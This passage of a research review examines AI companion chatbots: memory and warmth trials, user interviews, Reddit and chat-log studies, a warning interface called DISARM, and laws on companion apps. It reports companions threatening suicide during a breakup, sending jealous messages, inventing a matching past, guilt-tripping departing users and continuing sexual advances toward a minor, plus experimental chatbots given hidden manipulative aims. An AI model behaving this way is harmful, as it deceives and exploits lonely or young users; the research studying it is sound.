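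Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2 per cent of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. A chatbot can evidently replace some human contact without being warm, manipulative or even personal.

The effect was small, though, and everyone knew which group they were in. People who had just given up AI may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. Two weeks after the trial, the groups differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people answered that survey, 76 per cent of the two-week group and 66 per cent of the one-day group. The loneliness result may therefore depend partly on who responded.

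Zhao and colleagues also found that people who normally spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from stopping. If heavy use caused loneliness, we would expect heavier users to benefit more. This is a reason to be careful with the correlation in the MIT and OpenAI trial, although people who use ChatGPT to write reports may differ from people who use it for company.

### Switching memory on and off

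Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 999 people to a chatbot with memory and 997 to one without. After each conversation, GPT-4o summarised what the person had said, including facts, preferences and emotions, and the advice given. The chatbot received these summaries in later conversations, with instructions to use them. By the last day, it could draw on up to nineteen earlier conversations.

When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember them, people gave it 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Memory made almost no difference to anything else. It didn't make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it had no significant effect on emotional or social health. Memory made people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend, by 2.98 points (interval 0.47 to 5.50), compared with 14.48 for warmth. Memory also made AI seem more conscious, by 4.53 points.

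Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm chatbot rated it 13.2 points higher on seeming to remember them. A user who feels known by a companion chatbot may therefore be responding to its manner rather than to anything it has stored.

With about 1,000 people in each group, a simple calculation suggests that the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Memory could still have had a smaller effect, but it probably didn't have a large one on the average person.

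These results still don't isolate the effect of an emotional history, because half of the participants discussed policy, and the chatbot mostly remembered those participants' opinions on things like taxes. The main statistical analysis estimates a single effect of memory across both topics and doesn't test whether memory mattered more when people had confided in the chatbot. The policy half could have diluted a strong effect in the emotional half, but the overall effects are so small that this would be surprising.

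*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) focuses on personal information. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships with other people. One group's chatbot had no personal information, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third's had a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life events, hobbies and psychological traits.

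Neither kind of information made people feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness increased at about the same rate in every group over the five days, so people were responding to repeated contact rather than to what the chatbot knew. The information also had no significant effect on how much people said they had disclosed, or on how many impossible suggestions they accepted in a test of over-reliance.

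Two less certain results point the other way. The researchers counted what people disclosed in their messages, and the count rose faster when the chatbot had a memory. People with that chatbot also accepted more of its plausible suggestions in the over-reliance test. The researchers had not planned either comparison and did not correct for how many they made, so both results may be due to chance. If the first result is real, people could disclose more as the chatbot remembers more, adding further to its memory, without feeling that they are being more open.

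Both groups with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot already has information about them in their first conversation. But the chatbot with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on that day. They acknowledge in a footnote that both personalised chatbots had extra instructions on how to personalise, and that these may explain the result.

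The five-day trial was designed to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. By the fifth day, the chatbot had summaries of little more than an hour of conversation, whereas Ruth's companion can draw on months of evening conversations.

In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of stress management, one version of a chatbot remembered measurements from a wearable sensor. People found this version more personal and wrote more about their bodies, but did not use significantly more words for distress or emotion. Users of both versions wanted the chatbot to remember more of their conversations, so people may well welcome the feature that makes it possible to keep a history of their emotions.

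### What a trial of emotional history would have to measure

Both memory trials used chatbots meant to be useful or friendly. The trials show that memory alone does little to attach people to a chatbot, but not how much it would help a chatbot exploit people. No trial described here gave a chatbot a hidden aim and randomly varied whether it could use what people had confided in it over weeks.

A better trial would let all participants build up a history with a companion chatbot first, which might take three months. Researchers would then randomly assign each participant's chatbot to retrieve everything from that history, only plain facts such as names and jobs, or nothing. If memory is on or off from the first day, people may disclose different amounts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of disclosing more from the effect of the chatbot using what they disclosed. Comparing the full-memory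 and plain-facts groups would show whether the emotional material adds anything.

The chatbots would also need different aims. Half could be neutral, and half could favour one of two harmless options, such as one charity over another. As in the earlier experiments with hidden aims, ethical limits would probably make the trial underestimate what an unscrupulous company could achieve.

Such a trial would have to be large. A standard comparison of two groups needs about 15.7/d² people in each, where d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between people whose chatbot has memory and people whose chatbot doesn't takes about 1,570 in each group, or 3,140 in all. The more important question is whether memory makes a chatbot's hidden aim more effective. Answering it means comparing one difference with another, which takes four times as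 many people, about 12,500, to detect an effect of the same size. Measuring each person repeatedly would reduce the number, but a trial of a few hundred people could easily miss the effect.

To measure dependence separately, researchers could ask everyone to give up the companion for two weeks at the end, as Zhao's team did with AI assistants, and record how many managed it and whom they turned to instead. They would also need to count disclosures in the messages, because in the five-day trial people's impressions of how much they had disclosed did not match the counts. Trials of a few weeks may also be too short. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.ai users for about a year, but it was a survey and did not assign anyone to use a companion or stop using one.

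Kirk's team has already collected some relevant data. Each week, participants discussed moral dilemmas with the chatbot, and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Half of the chatbots had a memory, so the team could test whether weeks of stored conversation made them more persuasive. The researchers plan to publish that analysis separately.

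## User accounts and chat records from deployed companions

The trials used chatbots that researchers had kept fairly harmless, and none lasted longer than six weeks. Some users of commercial companions have had them for a year or more. Users' interviews, posts and chat logs describe chatbot behaviour that researchers could not ethically inflict on volunteers. But these users chose their companions themselves, and most also chose which parts of the relationship to show.

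### Sixteen young adults with AI partners

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, published in September 2026, reports interviews with 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Six had a relationship with a general-purpose system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, rather than a companion app.

Some of the chatbots pushed for a closer relationship. One ended an essay it wrote for its user by thanking "my human partner", and when she asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing. Others acted needy. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved it or only wanted it to fulfil some need, however much she reassured it. She came to think a companion might need company more than its user does.

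In the most serious case, a 21-year-old woman's Character.ai companion seemed like a gentleman at first, but later insulted her and objected to what she wore. When she wanted to break up, it begged her not to leave and threatened to kill itself. She knew the companion wasn't real, but the threat frightened her so much that she is scared to try another AI relationship.

Another user had based this companion on a book character with a mental illness. She hadn't read the book. The model may have been playing the part, so the threat is weak evidence that the company wanted its chatbots to hold on to users this way. But it does show that a platform with characters made by other users can expose someone to a suicide threat without warning.

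### Which lines used what people had disclosed

Many of the researchers' examples are detailed enough to show how much personal information the companions' behaviour required, although the researchers did not sort the behaviour this way.

| What the companion did | What it needed to know |
|---|---|
| Ended its messages with another question | Nothing about the user |
| Told a user who returned after several years that it had missed her | That she had been away |
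| Threatened suicide during a break-up | That the user was leaving |
| Answered a complaint about studying by worrying that the user would stop talking to it | The message it was answering |
| Said "you have me" to a user afraid of dying alone | The message it was answering |
| Suggested that a user's parents might not understand why a concert mattered to her, and promised to stay by her side | The family disagreement she had described |
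| Claimed to be autistic too, with a family that hated it | The user's autism and family problems |
| Sent jealous notifications while a user was visiting her boyfriend | Her relationship and the trip |

The harshest line in the table needed almost no personal information and would have made as much sense to anyone else who tried to leave. The lines that drew on what users had disclosed were mostly gentler, and people often liked them. The autistic user felt that he and his companion could relate to each other. He said this helped his mental health and made the $40 he paid worthwhile.

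His case comes closest to the worry about emotional histories. He told the companion about something painful, and it invented a matching past for itself. He was paying partly to feel understood. Whether this was manipulation depends on how far he believed the story and whether he would have felt comforted without it. A human friend who made up such a past would be deceiving him, even if the friendship did him good.

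The jealous notifications are a clearer example of personal information used against someone's interests. The companion asked the woman why she was with another person and claimed it could be better than him. She had already started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" because the companion reacted more calmly to that false description.

Several participants said that being remembered made them care more about the companion. One felt closer to hers as it learned about her. Another said that when the companion recalled an old detail days later, it seemed a sign that he really cared. These accounts seem to conflict with the trial by Kirk's team, in which memory had little effect on attachment. But people are not always good at explaining their own feelings, and in that trial a warm manner made even a chatbot without memory seem to remember its user. Memory may also matter more in a long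 romance than it does over four weeks.

Some of the pressure directly earned the company money. When one woman argued with her companion, it would block her and she would have to win it back. This used up her daily free messages, and she then had to pay for more. This kind of pressure needs no personal information except that she wants to make up.

The researchers conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto their users". Their evidence shows that the chatbots behaved this way, but they interviewed users, not developers, so they can't show that anyone planned it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as a romantic partner, expressed the worry that a user might stop talking to it once he was busy or his life improved. The study had 16 participants, some of whom the researchers approached because they had posted about their relationships, so it also can't show how common such behavior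 is.

### Screenshots from Replika users

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger collection in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*. They downloaded six years of posts from the main Reddit forum for Replika users, up to March 2023, and used software to read the text in the screenshots. This gave them 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 people, each with the post that explained it. They combined their own reading with automated analysis and found harmful behaviour by the companion in 10,371 of the excerpts, or 29.3 per cent.

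The researchers sorted the companions' harmful behaviour into six categories: relational transgression, harassment, verbal abuse, self-harm, misinformation and privacy violations. They also classified the companion's role in each harm by how much it did to start the harm and how deeply it was involved. A companion that insults its user unprompted is more responsible than one that goes along with a user's harmful idea.

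The 29.3 per cent is a share of the Replika conversations that users chose to post, not of all Replika conversations, and few people post a screenshot of an uneventful chat. Suppose 1 per cent of exchanges were harmful, and users were 40 times as likely to post a harmful exchange as an ordinary one. In every 100 exchanges, the harmful one would then count for 40 and the other 99 for one each, so harmful exchanges would make up 40/139 of the posts, or about 29 per cent. The true rate could be higher or lower than 1 per cent, because nobody knows how selective people are.

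The collection is still good evidence that these behaviours occurred, and that they were common enough for thousands of examples to reach one forum. It is less useful for showing how personal information contributed. A screenshot usually contains a few exchanges and no record of what the app had stored, so a remark that seems to exploit something the user once confided may have matched it by chance. The excerpts also end in early 2023, and current models may behave quite differently.

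### Guilt and loss in teenagers' posts

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a September 2026 study of teenagers, also uses Reddit, but looks at what people wrote about their companions. The researchers searched 895,600 posts from 260 communities for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse. They then used GPT-4o-mini to select posts that someone aged 13 to 17 had probably written. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95 per cent of the model's selections matched the reference labels, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have selected. The researchers did not verify anyone's age.

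They ended up with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, which they grouped into 53 topics with the help of software. Because they had searched for distress and dependence, the number of posts on these subjects doesn't indicate how many teenagers have such problems.

One user wrote that a character acted upset whenever they said they would be away. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". The researchers lightly reworded the quotations to protect people's identities. Guilt did not explain why people stayed to talk to Jessie after knowing her for fifteen minutes, but these posts suggest that it can matter in a longer relationship, even when the user knows the companion is artificial.

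The chatbot may have had no information about the schoolmate. A general expression of sadness about being left can be enough to affect a user who connects it to a private situation. Jessie's message had a similar effect on the participant it reminded of a former partner. In such cases the user supplies the personal information, so deleting the company's stored data would not remove the effect.

Users also kept reminding characters of forgotten details, copied old conversations into new accounts, and grieved when an update changed a companion's personality. One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access "felt unbearable". A user who recreated a character on another service might get the facts right but still feel that it was someone else. A shared history can therefore keep people paying even if the chatbot never uses it to say anything manipulative.

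Harm also came from chatbots failing to act on information that should have restrained them. In one post, a user described a character that continued its sexual advances after the user had said they were underage.

Other teenagers described benefits. One practised romantic conversations with an AI and gained the confidence to confess their feelings to a crush. Another tried out different pronouns, which had felt more awkward with people. These uses depend on the same privacy and responsiveness that lead people to rely on the chatbot, so a rule that removed those features would also remove these benefits.

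### Signs of overreliance in donated conversations

Forum posts leave out most of a user's relationship with a chatbot. *From Reliance to Overreliance*, from November 2026, partly avoids this problem by using chat histories that Replika and Character.ai users donated. After removing conversations that were only fictional roleplay, the researchers had 114 conversations from 110 adults.

Three to five people read each conversation and marked every message that fitted one of 14 behaviours associated with emotional overreliance. They also looked for 35 kinds of harm, and counted one only if it was linked to the chatbot and not just to problems elsewhere in the user's life. A label was kept if most readers agreed on it. Their agreement before discussion was fairly good, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

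At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2 per cent of conversations, but in only 9.8 per cent of users' messages. Five conversations contained 61 per cent of all the marked messages. Observable harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5 per cent).

Much of the 63.2 per cent figure comes from behaviour that a companion app exists to encourage. Sharing details of one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion made up 62 per cent of the instances. Stronger signs were rare. In five instances people said that they had no need to talk to others, and the readers found one case of compulsive return. The researchers say that these behaviours do not establish harm or clinical dependence.

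The links between overreliance and harm are also hard to interpret. Emotional dependence on the AI is one of the 14 behaviours, and dependency is one of the 35 harms, so the two will tend to appear together partly because their definitions are similar. Some of the recorded harm came from reasonable advice. One woman became very distressed when her companion encouraged her to see a therapist, because she could not afford one.

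In another case, a man told his Replika companion that his wife had cheated on him, and the chatbot asked for his name. He was heartbroken and felt that it wasn't listening. A chatbot can also hurt a person in pain by ignoring what they have just said, which is relevant to concerns about companions remembering too much.

Only 63 people in the wider collection donated chat histories with usable dates, and at least half of those histories covered no more than about two and a half hours. The conversations can show what reliance looks like, but few could capture its development over months.

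### Whether to call it addiction

Researchers who describe heavy companion use as addiction generally rely on psychologist Mark Griffiths's model of six signs. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), changes their mood, takes up more and more time (tolerance), causes distress when it stops (withdrawal), conflicts with the rest of their life, and draws them back after they try to quit (relapse).

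Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, looked for these signs in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. They extracted 8,207 interactions with AI companions and identified ten roles the chatbots played, such as soulmate, coach and guardian. Chatbots acting as romantic partners were often associated with changes in mood (38 per cent) and strong attachment (15 per cent). Disruption to the user's life was more common with coaches (25 per cent) and guardians (19 per cent).

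The result for coaches, which is surprising if one assumes that romance is the dangerous use, may arise because people whose lives are already in disarray are more likely to look for a coach. In that case, the disruption came first. Chen, Ciriello and colleagues (2026) face a similar difficulty in a survey of 277 active companion users. They tested whether loneliness predicts intimacy with a companion, taking account of age and how secure people feel in relationships, and they acknowledge that a survey taken at one time provides little evidence about cause.

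Agarwal and colleagues inferred signs of addiction from what people had written and did not diagnose anyone. They also renamed some of the signs, changing "tolerance" to "attachment to chatbot". This makes the addiction model easier to apply to companions, but someone can be attached to a chatbot without needing more of it to get the same effect. Changes in mood are an even weaker sign, since most people who talk to a friend after a bad day hope to feel better. The researchers limited their sample from the largest community, devoted to Character.ai, to popular posts, which may favour dramatic stories.

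In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who escape into roleplay, people who treat the chatbot as a companion, and people caught in endless rounds of questions and answers. According to Neuroscience News, they analysed hundreds of users' experiences and found all six signs of addiction, including failed attempts to quit. They partly blame companies' design choices, such as messages that try to make people feel guilty for deleting an account.

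The message a company shows users who try to delete their accounts is better evidence of its intent than most of what users report. The company normally writes or at least approves that message, whereas the model may have improvised a companion's plea. Everyone who tries to delete an account also sees the message, whatever the company knows about them.

People can be strongly attached to a companion without being addicted to it. De Freitas, whose work Harvard's D3 Institute summarises, does not regard attachment to companions as harmful in itself. He distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind that can cause anxiety, for instance when a companion responds inconsistently.

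Addiction seems too strong a word for users in general. Several of the six signs also describe being in love, and in the three-week trial described earlier, most people stopped using their companion when it ended. But some individual accounts are hard to describe in milder terms. One of the teenagers gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another had a panic attack when the site was down. Conflict with the rest of life and failed attempts to stop seem the most useful signs of addiction, because ordinary affection is less likely to explain them.

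The choice of word matters partly because people who call the problem addiction may try to treat the user, while those who call it manipulation may try to change the product. The two can also occur separately. A person can become unable to give up a chatbot that has never pressed them to stay, and Jessie's plea could manipulate someone into staying an extra minute without any risk of addiction.

### Rates in 1.5 million conversations with Claude

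None of these studies can measure how often harmful conversations occur, because people chose what to post or donate. A company's own records also include ordinary conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, using an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic.

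The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their values. This is broader than emotional manipulation because it can include cases where the user got exactly what they asked for. In one pattern, people had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send them. Some later regretted it, and the researchers quote the phrase "it wasn't me".

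The most common severe risk, that the user's beliefs would become distorted, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. About one conversation in 300, or 5,000 in the sample, showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The risk of disempowerment was higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones, and generally rose with the user's vulnerability.

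These rates are per conversation, not per person. A thousand flagged conversations could come from a thousand people, or from ten people who had a hundred each. The rates also can't be applied to companion apps, where a much larger share of conversations is about personal matters and the chatbot may be playing a jealous lover. The researchers usually could not tell what users went on to believe or do, so most of the figures describe a risk rather than an observed harm.

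For privacy reasons, the researchers studied each conversation separately. They could detect that someone was vulnerable from what that person had just written, but could not follow a disclosure from one month to the next. So although they had access to a company's own records, they did not examine the effect of a stored emotional history.

The users who approved of harmful replies in the experiment by Williams and colleagues were simulated, but there is also some evidence from real users. Among conversations that real users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training on such ratings could therefore reinforce the behaviour. But people may sincerely want to hand over some decisions, and those who rate conversations may not be typical users.

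In the same feedback data, conversations with this potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The models had changed, but the people sending feedback may have changed too, or how much they trusted AI.

### What lawsuits can establish

Court cases are another way to see private conversations. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon team that is reading court documents to find out how relationships with chatbots develop and how some escalate. These documents can cover a relationship in far more detail than a screenshot, but they are an extreme sample because people rarely sue over a companion that helped them. Each side's lawyers also choose the passages that help their case.

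The mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III brought the best-known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. *From Reliance to Overreliance* recounts her allegations that he formed a strong attachment to a Character.ai character, came to see it as a romantic partner and withdrew from much of his offline life. He later died by suicide. The complaint gives only one side's account.

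In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true and considers whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so this ruling was not a finding about what had happened. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so the case did not produce a verdict on whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

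A trial might have helped show what companies intend, which is the question users' accounts leave most open. Users can report what a companion said, and researchers can count how often it said such things, but neither group can see a company's internal messages or test results. A court can order a company to hand those over, but if a case settles early, the public may never see them.

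## Protective measures: less data, warnings and legal limits

Lawsuits come after the harm, but a company or government can try to prevent it by limiting what a chatbot knows about its users, warning users about manipulation, or restricting what the chatbot says and does. Which of these would work depends on how much personal information a chatbot needs to influence someone. Jessie's curiosity hook worked on people who had been chatting for five minutes, so a law requiring companies to delete old conversations would not have weakened it.

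### Deleting memories and keeping them from advertisers

If Ruth deletes the note about her brother, her companion can no longer compare its waiting with his. A scammer who breaks into the app won't find the unanswered calls, and advertisers can't use them to sell her something. Deletion is a good remedy for harms like these, which depend on a stored history. But the app may keep a conclusion it drew from the note, such as that Ruth dreads letting people down. She will also probably mention her brother again, and the app can save a new note. Her companion can also still beg her to stay, because that takes no information about her.

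Few people look through their saved memories, so the default setting matters. In September 2026, California's governor signed Adam's Law, which covers children's use of companion chatbots. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that companies will have to turn off memory of earlier conversations by default for children, with separate provisions for those aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change the default. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill defined this memory as the use of "information or analysis", which seems to cover a model's conclusions as well as the facts it has saved.

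This default would probably do little to stop children becoming attached to a chatbot if they respond like the adults in the four-week trial by Kirk's team, where warmth mattered far more than memory. The stronger argument for the default is that a company can't exploit personal details it hasn't stored.

Adam's Law also bans companies from using what a child says in a chat to target adverts, and from selling personal information the chatbot has gathered. Companies can still show adverts based on what the child is looking for in the current session, provided they don't use this to build a profile. These rules wouldn't stop a companion from promoting its own paid plan, so the law separately requires companies to take reasonable steps against chatbots that present spending as necessary to keep the relationship going.

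Some data measures give users more access to their history instead of deleting it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends letting users control what a companion remembers, take their data to another service, and get practical and emotional support when they leave. If Ruth could move her companion's memories to a rival app, the fear of losing them would no longer keep her paying. But a second company would then hold the same sensitive history.

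### Control over what a model infers

Most of these measures deal with what users have said, but a model can also infer things they never said. When Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT users inferences drawn from their own chats, the users' comfort depended heavily on who would use the inferences. On a scale from 1 to 5, average comfort was 3.75 when the chatbot's provider would use an inference to improve future conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it to target adverts, and 2.34 when outside apps would use it to act on the person's behalf. They were least comfortable with inferences about their relationships, the closest thing in the study to an emotional history, with averages of 3.11, 2.09 and 2.03 for the same three uses.

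Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, with an average comfort of 1.74. One participant had written about caring for someone while studying, and the system remarked on how she persevered under strain. She found this sensitive and was surprised by how much she had shared. Others objected to mistakes. One had pasted in a job description, and the system mistook a detail in it for a fact about the participant.

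Monteiro and colleagues argue that collecting less data can't fully solve this problem. People have to give a chatbot some context to get useful help, and earlier research found that they struggle to predict what a model will infer from it. The researchers propose letting users see the messages behind each inference and then correct the inference, restrict who can use it or let it expire. They acknowledge that reviewing every inference would take a lot of effort.

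Such controls would suit the participants, who mostly trusted the provider and worried about everyone else. But the provider of a companion app may itself have a reason to exploit the user. The farewell messages came from the apps' own chatbots, with no advertiser involved. A rule based only on what makes people uncomfortable would therefore restrict outsiders and leave the company free to use a person's history to keep them talking. The participants were also judging a general assistant, and might have been warier of a companion they had confided in for months.

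### Warnings during a conversation

Warnings can work against influence that uses no stored information. Smith and colleagues tested DISARM, an interface that warns people about manipulation while they chat. They analysed data from 488 American adults, who each asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they picked. The chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had no profile of the participant but had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions.

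The researchers had randomly assigned 238 of these people to use DISARM and 250 to use an ordinary chat window. With DISARM, a notice after the chatbot's third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure it had just used. Later replies carried a small label whenever the chatbot used a manipulative tactic. People could open a reply to see the suspicious words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

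| | Ordinary chat window | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, from 0 to 100 | 15.30 points | 3.30 points |
| Intention to follow at least some of the advice, from 1 to 7 | 4.24 | 3.23 |
| The same intention after learning the hidden aim | 3.63 | 2.81 |

After adjusting for topic, the warnings reduced the shift in belief by 12.1 points (95 per cent interval 7.9 to 16.3). They also reduced people's inclination to follow the advice by about one point on the seven-point scale. This rating is the experiment's closest measure of choices, since nobody spent money or acted on anything. People often fail to do what they say they intend to, and participants who had just read that a chatbot was manipulative may have been reluctant to admit that it had convinced them.

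The last row suggests that timing matters. People with the ordinary window learned about the hidden aim only after the conversation. Even then, they were more inclined to follow the advice than the DISARM group had been before hearing the full explanation, so the advice evidently still had some influence. However, DISARM also gave people more detail about what the chatbot was doing, which may explain part of the difference.

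People didn't need to argue with the chatbot to benefit from the warnings. About 40 per cent of the messages from the DISARM group showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's view, but they may already have been easier to persuade.

Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the results don't show how often the interface puts people off good advice. Testing that would require an honest chatbot and some mistaken warnings. By the end, the DISARM group's belief that AI assistants generally have users' best interests in mind had fallen from 4.61 to 4.18 out of 7, while the other group's had hardly changed, which suggests a wider loss of trust. Smith and colleagues also tested only one conversation per person, and people may learn to ignore a label that appears every evening.

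### Detecting manipulation from the text

DISARM was accurate partly because its interface took its labels from the chatbot's own plans and didn't have to detect manipulation. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that named the tactic and hidden aim it would use. A company that wanted to manipulate its users would be unlikely to give such plans to a tool that exposes the manipulation.

An independent detector would have to work from the conversation alone. Smith and colleagues tried this with 100 replies and gave up. Two of the researchers labelled the replies separately and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49 (the maximum is 1). A language model's labels barely matched theirs, with a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11. When trained people disagree this much about which replies are manipulative, it is hard to say what a correct detector would report.

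Better detection might still miss the most influential conversations. In the earlier experiment by Shen and colleagues, existing measures of manipulation were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. DISARM may have worked because it revealed the hidden aim, and the labels on individual tactics may have added little, but the researchers didn't test its parts separately. If revealing the aim is what helped, requiring companies to disclose what they have instructed or trained a chatbot to achieve could protect people more than software that detects guilt trips.

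### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a simpler warning, which reminds users that they are talking to a machine. This helps people who are confused about that. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who object that users of companion chatbots already know this. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge them or gossip. A reminder could therefore encourage them to disclose more, and disclosure tends to make people feel closer to the listener.

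Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminding isolated people that the one thing that makes them feel less alone isn't human could hurt them. Their opinion paper draws on earlier research and didn't test reminders, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But users' accounts support the first part of their argument. The woman whose Character.ai companion threatened suicide knew it wasn't real, but the threat still frightened her.

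The reminders are also poorly timed. Laws in New York and California require them every three hours in long sessions, although California's requirement applies only to minors. Teenagers who chat through the night would see them, but in the MIT and OpenAI trial nobody averaged even half an hour a day with the chatbot, so few if any participants would have. A farewell message takes effect within seconds, and a person could receive one every night without ever using the app long enough to see a reminder.

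### What the law covers in December 2026

Laws on chatbots differ in whether they regulate data, disclosure, design or outcomes. In the table, "no known penalty" means no widely reported case, though regulators may have investigated companies in private.

| Measure | What it regulates | Status in December 2026 | Use against emotional manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Design and outcome | Bans have applied since February 2025 | No known penalty |
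| California's SB 243 | Mainly disclosure, and responses to suicide risk | In force since 1 January 2026 | No known penalty |
| California's Adam's Law | Data, disclosure and design, for children | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Not yet in force |
| New York's first companion law | Disclosure, and responses to suicide risk | In force since 5 November 2025 | No known penalty |
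| New York's ban on unsafe features | Mainly design, for under-18s | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| China's rules on human-like services | Data, disclosure and design | In force since 15 July 2026 | No known penalty |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Nothing directly; it collects information | Opened in September 2025 | Cannot itself impose penalties |
| Italy's decision against Replika | Data | €5 million fine, announced in 2025 | The fine was for privacy failures |

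The European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation in general. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A company can break either ban without intending to harm anyone.

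A regulator would find it difficult to prove these conditions for a companion app. Jessie's plea kept people for an extra 26 seconds on average, which is not significant harm by itself. Under the Act's introductory text, harm can accumulate over time, so a year of such pleas to one person might qualify. But the regulator would then have to show what that person would have decided without them, and the experiments measure only average effects on groups. The second ban may not cover Ruth either, because grief and loneliness are not on its list of vulnerabilities.

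California's SB 243 is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on proving harm. Companies must make certain disclosures and have procedures for dealing with suicide and self-harm, and they have extra duties when they know a user is a minor (Mondaq, *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect*, 2026). People can sue for $1,000 per violation (Mondaq, *AI Chatbot Regulation*, 2026).

An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to a July 2025 analysis published by the California Legislature. This would have covered most of the farewell tactics, for adults as well as children. Summaries of the final law don't include this requirement, so for adults, SB 243 leaves Jessie's plea legal as long as the user knows Jessie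 is a chatbot.

Adam's Law restores some of this protection for children. Companies must take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship. "Please don't leave, I need you!" would break at least the first two rules. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation, and up to $15,000 if the violation was intentional. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over some violations.

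New York's first companion law resembles SB 243. It requires a notice at the start of use and at least every three hours, along with a crisis procedure, and penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mondaq's *State "Companion Bot" Laws*. The state's new law, signed in October 2026, prohibits certain output to under-18s. The law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the bill lists flattery, emotional appeals and any suggestion that the chatbot has a relationship with the user. A regulator would only have to show that the chatbot produced the banned output, not that it changed what anyone did. The curiosity hook might not be covered, since "I want to say one more thing" contains neither flattery nor an obvious emotional appeal.

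China's rules apply to adults as well as children. A draft published by its internet regulator in December 2025 prohibited emotional manipulation and services designed to addict users or replace their social contacts. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and limited how companies could share users' conversations or train models on them. Companion services also had to provide an easy way to exit and stop promptly when a user asked to leave. That requirement would directly address farewell tactics, and companies could comply without knowing anything about the user. The version that took effect in July 2026 may differ from the draft.

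The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.ai, to explain how they make money from engagement, use personal information and test for harm. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* describes this as part of a "federal enforcement push", but this type of order only requires companies to provide information. Their answers might still show whether anyone chose a manipulative design on purpose, which audits and users' reports cannot establish.

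Italy's case against Replika shows that a regulator can worry about emotional harm but penalise something else. In February 2023, the data protection authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop using Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It later fined Luka for lacking a proper legal basis for using people's data, explaining its practices poorly and failing to check ages. Luka could have corrected all three without changing how Replika responded when users said goodbye.

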